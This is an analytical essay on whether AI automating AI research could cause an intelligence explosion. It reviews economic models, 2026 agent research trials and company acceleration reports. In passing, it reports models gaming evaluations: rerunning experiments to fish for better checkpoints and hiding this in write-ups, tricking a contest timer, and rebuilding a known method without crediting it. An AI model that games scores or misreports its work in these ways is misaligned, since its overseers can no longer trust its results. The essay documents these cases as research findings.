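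The pace of progress then depends on the returns to research. After allowing for fixed computing power, Davidson and Houlden use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their estimate is much higher than Ho and Whitfill's corrected figures, partly because they adjust it upward to account for AIs becoming smarter as well as more numerous. They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They think thirty years of progress in one would probably require a radically new approach to AI. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

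Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the usual models because they treat smarter AIs as equivalent to more AIs. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, and research is then limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, an AI company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. An intelligence explosion requires the returns on both to be above 1.

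On efficiency, the computing power that AI needs for a given task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold. That puts the returns at 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

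All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges of the inputs reflect published estimates that are poor.

A bigger reason for caution is that the model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli states, and counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If experiments took up two thirds of research, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, the returns on efficiency would have to be above 3 instead of above 1 for an explosion to happen. Only 2.5% of the simulations put them above 2.52, so fewer than 2.5% would produce an explosion. This is a rough way to combine two models, and Tadepalli also leaves out the possibility that AI will choose research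 directions better than any person, which would make an explosion more likely. But it shows how much of the 49% depends on assuming that computers for experiments are never in short supply.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical still, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, even if AI did all the work. Naam reasons that each further improvement in AI takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. If Naam's measure of strength is comparable with *r*, this implies a lower value than any estimate above, since even Ho and Whitfill's 0.3 would only have to roughly triple for the feedback to sustain itself.

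Naam draws on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists (METR 2026). Chan and colleagues cite the same paper for the much less reassuring judgement that the productivity gains from newer AI systems have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They and Naam could both be right if the feedback is weak now but strengthens quickly as AI takes over more of the research. The speed-ups that AI companies have measured are relevant evidence, but nobody outside the companies has the data that would settle the question. Chan and colleagues want governments to make the companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

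Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies in any case, and acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

### Experiments that must follow one another

In the growth equation, enough research effort can produce any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them worked on it, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

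Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives two reasons why AI research is similar. Within each training run, later calculations depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make a single run arbitrarily short. And researchers are useful only if they have different things to do and can learn from each other's results.

AIs should be easier to coordinate than people, but copies of one AI share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

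Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, finds evidence that extra agents let a company solve many problems faster, but that on harder problems the benefit of adding agents often shrinks very quickly and may disappear. This fits Trammell's argument, though the data are limited and cover only current agents.

Trammell's model adds tools that let researchers work in parallel, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents, and lets these tools improve over time. If they improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than AI itself, an explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly than AI itself, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest to the truth.

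Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the related question of how long it takes to get from one AI to its successor. When *r* is above 1, software quality in the growth equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Nobody expects that in reality, but some people expect growth to follow this curve for a while. Ord shows that this would require the time for each generation to shrink rapidly towards zero.

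Suppose each generation takes three months, and software becomes 2 times as good in the first, 4 times in the second, 8 times in the third and 16 times in the fourth. After a year it is 1,024 times as good. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the software's quality is still finite on every later date. Now suppose software only doubles in each generation, but each generation takes half as long as the last. The generations take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, so infinitely many fit into six months. The shrinking delay matters more than the size of each improvement. Ord expects any such period to end when developers can no longer shorten the time each generation takes.

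This is a serious problem for the calculation that gave a tenfold speed-up in 17 months. By the ninth doubling, software quality would have to double in about two weeks, but training runs can take three months or more. If each doubling had to wait for a three-month run, progress could never exceed one and a half times today's pace. To reach ten times today's pace with runs of that length, each new model would need software about a hundred times as good as the last one's.

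Developers might avoid some of this wait by training a finished model further, which is quicker than starting again. They could also use better software to shorten training runs instead of making models more capable. If methods became ten times as efficient, training an equally good model would take about nine days instead of three months. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which some of the progress goes into shortening runs, and their main conclusions held. But Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would hold research back.

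To test some of this, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If a thousand agents did little better than a hundred, something other than the number of researchers would be limiting progress. Repeating the test with better tools for coordinating the agents would show how much those tools can ease that limit.

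## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Most of the economic models assume AI systems that can do a human researcher's job. In 2026 several groups tested how close current systems are to this. They gave AI agents a research problem and a budget for experiments, then compared the agents' results with people's results.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could match a recent human discovery it had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a technique of their own, write the code, run experiments and beat a strong existing method. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars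 (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour).

Epoch AI scored each technique by how much of SDPO's improvement over the existing method it achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a technique that scored 51.5 would get 15%. Sol's technique got 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced its score to 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

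Both models also exaggerated. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better. For example, if chance moves the score by about one point from run to run (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. A company with millions of AI researchers like these would soon run out of people to check their results.

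GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, did better. But their scores are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and had searched the code it was given for the name. Rebuilding a known method mostly tests memory and programming. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly.

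Neither of them matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This is some evidence for the gradual view, since even a model that had the right idea could not get the full benefit from it. But a better engineer might have matched the result with the same number of experiments.

The test also had no human control group. SDPO is one of the ideas that worked, and many other researchers were presumably trying ideas that didn't. A typical human researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours and asked for something as good as SDPO would probably have failed too. So the result shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new method on request, but it doesn't measure how far they are behind human researchers.

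### Two unpublished research questions

Much of AI research has no single score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) took questions from two papers that people had written but not yet published, so no model could have read the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

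For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

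The graders gave similar reasons for rejecting both. The agents had chosen their data and experiments badly, contributed nothing new and written papers that were very hard to follow. One agent had also tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

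Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the human researchers' early ones, but gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time supporting a negative result. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Giving up on an idea after one small test is risky because the test may miss a good idea. Suppose two of six ideas are good, and a small test detects a good idea only 30% of the time. An agent that tests each idea once will reject both good ones about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

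Neither agent was short of resources. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and the graders criticized their choice of experiments rather than the number they ran. This counts against the idea that AI research is always limited by how many experiments can be run. These agents could have learned much more from the same computing power if they had been better at deciding what to test and when to believe the results.

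AI reviewers told the agents about many of the same problems. In about fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews, the verdict was never better than a rejection. Both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

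The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them harder to please. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. In a test by other researchers, though, none of 117 papers written by agents reached the standard of a leading conference, so harsh grading probably doesn't fully explain the low grades.

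Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They also say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. This limit may have contributed to Fable 5's failure in Epoch AI's test, so the result could understate what Anthropic's best systems can do inside the company.

### Tests in which agents did well

Agents have done better when they had a clear score to improve. In one contest, the goal is to train a neural network as fast as possible, on a single chip, to recognise 94% of the small photographs in a standard collection called CIFAR-10. In July 2026, researchers gave Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, an improvement of 7.6%. The other two models did not beat the old record.

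Fable 5's main idea was to begin training on smaller copies of the pictures, 24 pixels wide instead of 32, and move to full size later, so that each early step takes less computing. People had used this trick for years in contests with larger pictures, but no published entry in this one had. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered it but never tried it. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that an existing entry already worked that way.

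All three models had thought of the idea, so the difference came from trying it. The idea was already known in the field, but much of ordinary research is applying known methods where nobody has used them.

Fable 5 cheated in this test too. The contest's timer showed a 22% improvement, but about two thirds of that disappeared when the researchers removed the tricks. One trick was to have the program wait 60 seconds before the clock started so that the chip could cool down and run faster.

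PostTrainBench, a test published in March 2026, gives an agent a small language model and ten hours on one chip to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own released versions of the models averaged 51.1%, though the developers had far more than ten hours and one chip. In one case an agent did better than the developers, raising a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version. But the agent was training the model for that one benchmark, while Google was training it for general use.

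The most impressive result is from Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

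Here *W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the student's score after learning from that teacher, and *C* is the score the student could reach at its full ability. If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. According to Anthropic, the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder reports that nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a shared forum for their findings and a server that scored their methods. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

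This was a big improvement at a low price, but the agents also had more time. Even working around the clock, the two people could have put in at most 336 hours. According to The Decoder's headline, the gain also disappeared in production. The agents had developed their methods on small models, the larger of which had four billion parameters, so the methods may work only on small models. Human researchers have had the same problem with small experiments.

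In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which the methods held up better. The agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of models without making the models less capable. They found fixes for all ten, and the best ones also worked on tests that Anthropic had withheld and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

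The 28 people in that comparison had up to eight hours, and Anthropic says the agents reached 85% through iterative testing. The agents' advantage seems to be that they can run many experiments, rather than that they need fewer. That could still make AI research much faster, as long as the experiments are small.

Unlike the tests above, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much AI speeds up a person. This pilot study randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

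Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than most, since it stops the best researchers from all choosing the same model. But the comparison is between two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also counts only hours of human work, and a researcher who needs half as many might still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### Whether the score explains the difference

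AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the successes come from narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. This fits most of the results. The CIFAR contest and Anthropic's two projects had clear scores, but the questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study did not.

But the models in Epoch AI's test also had a clear score and did badly. One explanation is slow feedback. A full run in the CIFAR contest takes about two seconds, so 3,000 GPU-hours is enough for more than five million runs. Testing a new way to train a language model takes far longer, so Sol and Fable 5 could try many fewer ideas and had less chance to repeat each experiment to average out the noise.

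Another explanation is that Epoch AI set a harder problem. Fable 5 broke the CIFAR record by borrowing a known trick, which gained 7.6%, but Epoch AI asked for a new technique as good as a successful human one. The best human ideas can gain much more than 7.6%. For example, the Muon method cut the time by 21% in a similar contest to train a small language model quickly.

The existing tests can't separate these explanations, because the task, the model and the budget all changed at once. A better test would give all the agents the same problem but make the score slower or noisier for some of them. Any drop in those agents' results would show how much they depend on quick, reliable feedback.

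A score also helps an agent notice that it is stuck. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stop improving at very different scores, and that much more computing power doesn't close the gap. Each run keeps returning to similar ideas. The remedy is to make several copies of the agent with its files but without its conversation, let them work for a while, and continue with whichever scores highest. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this did 66% better than a single run with the same computing power, and 44% better than taking the best of several separate runs.

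This might have helped the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which never started over. But somebody would have to decide which copy was doing the best research. An AI reviewer could do this if its judgement were reliable enough, and developers could then also use its verdicts for reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues think this is possible because the AI reviewers correctly rejected the two papers they reviewed, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

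These failures may not last long. In a November report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that publicly available models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to test. A failure by Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't establish a permanent limit on AI research. Still, the pattern across the tests is what the gradual view predicts for systems trained mostly on tasks that a program can score.

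### Predicting the result without the experiment

All of these agents ran experiments. A more direct test of whether thinking can replace experiments is to ask a model which of two ideas will work better before anyone tries either. Jiaxin Wen, who later worked on Anthropic's automated researcher, ran this test with Chenglei Si and other colleagues in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025).

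Researchers collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, along with results showing which did better. They used about 6,000 pairs to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict the better idea, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They then tested the system on 1,585 other pairs, all published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

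The system picked the better idea 77% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. On a smaller set of questions about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while a group of 25 human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. The experts' inability to tell in advance which of two published ideas would work better helps to explain why researchers run so many experiments, and it leaves a lot of room to improve on their predictions.

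The comparison with experts is less certain than the 77% figure. Its two percentages match 29 and 22 correct answers out of 45. If there were 45 pairs, someone guessing at random would score 64% or more about once in 30 tries.

The system's skill also came from earlier experiments. Models without the special training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with the same tool for finding papers. o3 was a much stronger reasoner than GPT-4.1, so training on thousands of past results seems to have helped more than better reasoning did. As with AlphaFold, the earlier experiments made some later ones unnecessary.

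Published ideas may also be easier to judge than the ones researchers choose between in practice. On unpublished ideas, including some that an AI proposed, accuracy fell to 63.6%. This is only modestly better than guessing, but it could save a lot of computing power.

Suppose one idea in ten works, and that a model can judge single ideas as accurately as it judged these pairs. With no model, a laboratory has to test ten ideas on average for each success. If it tests only the ideas the model approves, the numbers change as follows:

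| Accuracy of the model | Share of approved ideas that work | Tests per success | Good ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 63.6% | 16% | about 6 | 36% |
| 77% | 27% | about 4 | 23% |
| 95% | 68% | about 1.5 | 5% |

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, a 2026 follow-up by other researchers, tested whether language models could pick the better of two solutions to a data-analysis problem without running them. The models were right 61.5% of the time. The researchers then built an agent that used such predictions to decide which solutions to run. Although its predictions were often wrong, it reached good solutions about six times as fast as an agent that ran everything.

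The agent could tolerate those mistakes because it still tested the solutions it had picked. Without tests, errors would build up. If a project needs ten correct choices in a row and each is right 77% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.77^10, or about 7%. Even at 95% accuracy, the chance is only about 60%. An experiment after each choice would catch a mistake before the next choice depended on it.

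## What AI companies report about their own research

Outside researchers can usually test AI agents only on small research problems. AI companies can watch agents help with real research, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this work. Most of the figures measure activity, such as hours of agent time or lines of code, because activity is easy to count. Fewer measure how often agents finish what researchers ask of them, and fewer still measure whether the companies' models are improving faster. Activity has clearly risen a great deal, but people disagree about how much of it turns into progress.

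### Agent hours, code and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The figure measures only running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, so it doesn't mean that each researcher had gained the equivalent of three colleagues. It amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, including helper agents that other agents start. Time an agent spends on a dead end adds as much to the total as time spent finding a serious bug.

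Spending is slightly better evidence that agents are useful. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it could have sold that computing power or used it for experiments, so it evidently values the agents' work.

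The most relevant count for the gradual view is the number of experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. If progress depends on testing ideas, more tests should mean more progress. But OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without AI agents. The count also doesn't measure how much researchers learned from each experiment.

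Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. METR (2026) cites an Anthropic report that its model Mythos increased the amount of accepted code eightfold, but warns that code is a poor guide to research productivity.

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and every project needs a fixed amount of it. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could finish only twice as many projects, and so produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code must therefore mean that they now write much more of it per project. Some of the extra code is probably valuable, such as more tests of an idea. But most of it is code that people previously thought wasn't worth the time, so it is probably worth less per line than their earlier code.

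### How often agents finish a task

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises a second set of figures, which OpenAI published in November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

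Doubling an agent's success rate can far more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At 23% success, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours per task, which saves about 11 minutes. At 46%, the average is 2.12 hours, which saves about 53 minutes. So agents could have gone from nearly useless to quite helpful on these tasks in seven months. The researcher would still work only about 1.4 times as fast as without agents, because agents would fail more than half the time.

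The results also varied widely by task. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such code is fairly easy to test, so a lack of feedback probably doesn't explain the low figure.

The trend is harder to interpret because the researchers choose what to delegate. The success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at, but it understates the improvement if they have started to delegate harder tasks. OpenAI's September figures suggest that harder tasks are becoming more common, though high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what agents produced. For those earlier figures, OpenAI had an AI system judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed a lot of open-ended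 research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with benchmark results. Naam estimates from models' use inside OpenAI that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. Benchmarks predict that the same models would have the same success rate on tasks 33 times as long.

This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary work. But 80% is a demanding standard if some tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix a method that cannot work. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

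### Whether the models are improving faster

A company could delegate thousands of tasks to AI and still improve its models no faster than before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the follow-up to the September report, lists three measures of output: lines of code changed, research experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Only the index measures the models themselves, and more code and more experiments are useful to OpenAI only if they lead to better models.

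The most detailed outside study of results is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by the testing organisation METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

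METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company never released. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Epoch AI describes the best public scores as rising in a straight line since September 2024, which also suggests that the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace since late 2025. Anthropic could still have doubled its own pace,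 particularly if some of its improvement is in models that nobody outside the company has seen.

It also matters whether the scores jumped once or are now rising faster. A single jump could come from one unusually large model, while a steeper trend suggests that research has sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and the trend after the jump is still about 1.6 times as steep as before. dprkay accepts that METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, and guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. The data are too sparse to settle this, but on either reading Anthropic is improving its models faster than before.

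### What Anthropic redacted

Readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help rival companies move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

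dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration appears in METR's text only as a redacted "non-AI factor". Outsiders therefore can't judge whether that factor explains it better than AI assistance does.

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In a report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already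 have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors were more important in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

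The researchers themselves report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Even if the answers were accurate, the company might be moving only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the overall pace. The other 45% might be waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

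Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argued in September 2026 that delegated tasks do not add up to faster progress. This fits the trials in which agents did all the engineering but chose poor experiments. OpenAI accepts part of the argument, saying that the tasks AI is worst at will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures for code and experiments. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so a company that spends more on them soon runs out of tasks they can do.

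These are good reasons not to infer from 3.1 agent-workdays that progress has tripled. They are weaker evidence that progress has not sped up at all, because METR looked at the models themselves and found that it probably had. One researcher also gave METR a plausible explanation for the speedup. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they try far more of them. In this account, the time needed to write code had limited the number of experiments, so faster coding produced more feedback.

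The results may also lag behind the activity. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and the improvements they make with it show up only after the next model has finished training. If so, scores from October 2026 partly reflect the tools researchers had several months earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

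In October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a middle position, expecting AI to make engineering faster but not to lead to a general superintelligence. The first prediction fits the evidence well, since METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks. The second goes far beyond the evidence, because although agents may keep failing at open-ended research, a few months of data from two companies can't show that they always will.

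### AI or more computing power

OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more as other obstacles shrink. Its figures from August suggest that chips are already scarce. In one week, new security rules cut the chips allocated to experiments with its Astra model by 59.2%, but allocations to other models quickly rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, though these may have been less valuable.

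This makes it hard to tell how much of any acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But experiment compute is separate, and a company might also speed up by giving its researchers many more chips for testing ideas.

METR proposed a measure in July that could help to separate these effects. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. If an agent achieves an improvement of *A*(*x*) per cent for *x* dollars, and people need *c* dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the value of *x* at which

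*A*(*x*) = *x* / *c*.

The agent is the better choice until the budget is large enough to favor the person. The agent's budget covers both the cost of running the model and the chips for its experiments, so the agent gets no credit for progress that comes only from spending more on computing.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Over two years, people had cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Interviews with two leading contributors implied that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave several agents up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a reduction of about 4% at that rate. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Two older models' apparent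 gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

These horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put into the contest. They also depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400.

The contest also offers evidence on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Chips for experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contributors set 25 records between them and spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips. Six of those records added up to a 9.8% improvement. One of the two said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents put most of their effort into adjusting settings, which the contest's maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by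 giving the agents constant access to 32 chips, so the comparison is rough. Still, the people seem to have learned much more from each experiment.

This may not hold for the largest models. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, but METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a method works at full size.

The most useful way to measure how much AI contributes inside a company would be to compare researchers with and without agents on the same total budget, including chips. Suppose $2,500 bought a 1% improvement without agents and 2% with them. AI would then have doubled the return on research spending. If it bought 1% either way and the company was still progressing twice as fast, something else would have to be the cause, such as a larger budget. METR says such an experiment would be very informative but hard to organise.

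The Decoder points out that METR tested no model as recent as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Repeating the test with newer models would show whether agents are getting more out of each dollar or companies are spending more on them. METR expects agents to eventually outperform people at any budget, at which point the horizon will no longer exist. If that became true throughout frontier AI research, the field would count as automated by many definitions.

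## How forecasts from each side have fared

Some people on each side have made predictions specific enough to check, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed. If one side understands AI progress better, its predictions should have been more accurate.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six hard problems. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano, who expected AI to improve smoothly, said 8%, and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky, who expected AI to improve in jumps, said at least 16%. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

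In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model had the same time limits as the student contestants and no tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

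Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who started at 50% would move to 67%. Even that shift may be too large, because neither forecaster had thought about the question for long. Both also thought gold was unlikely, so neither view predicted it well.

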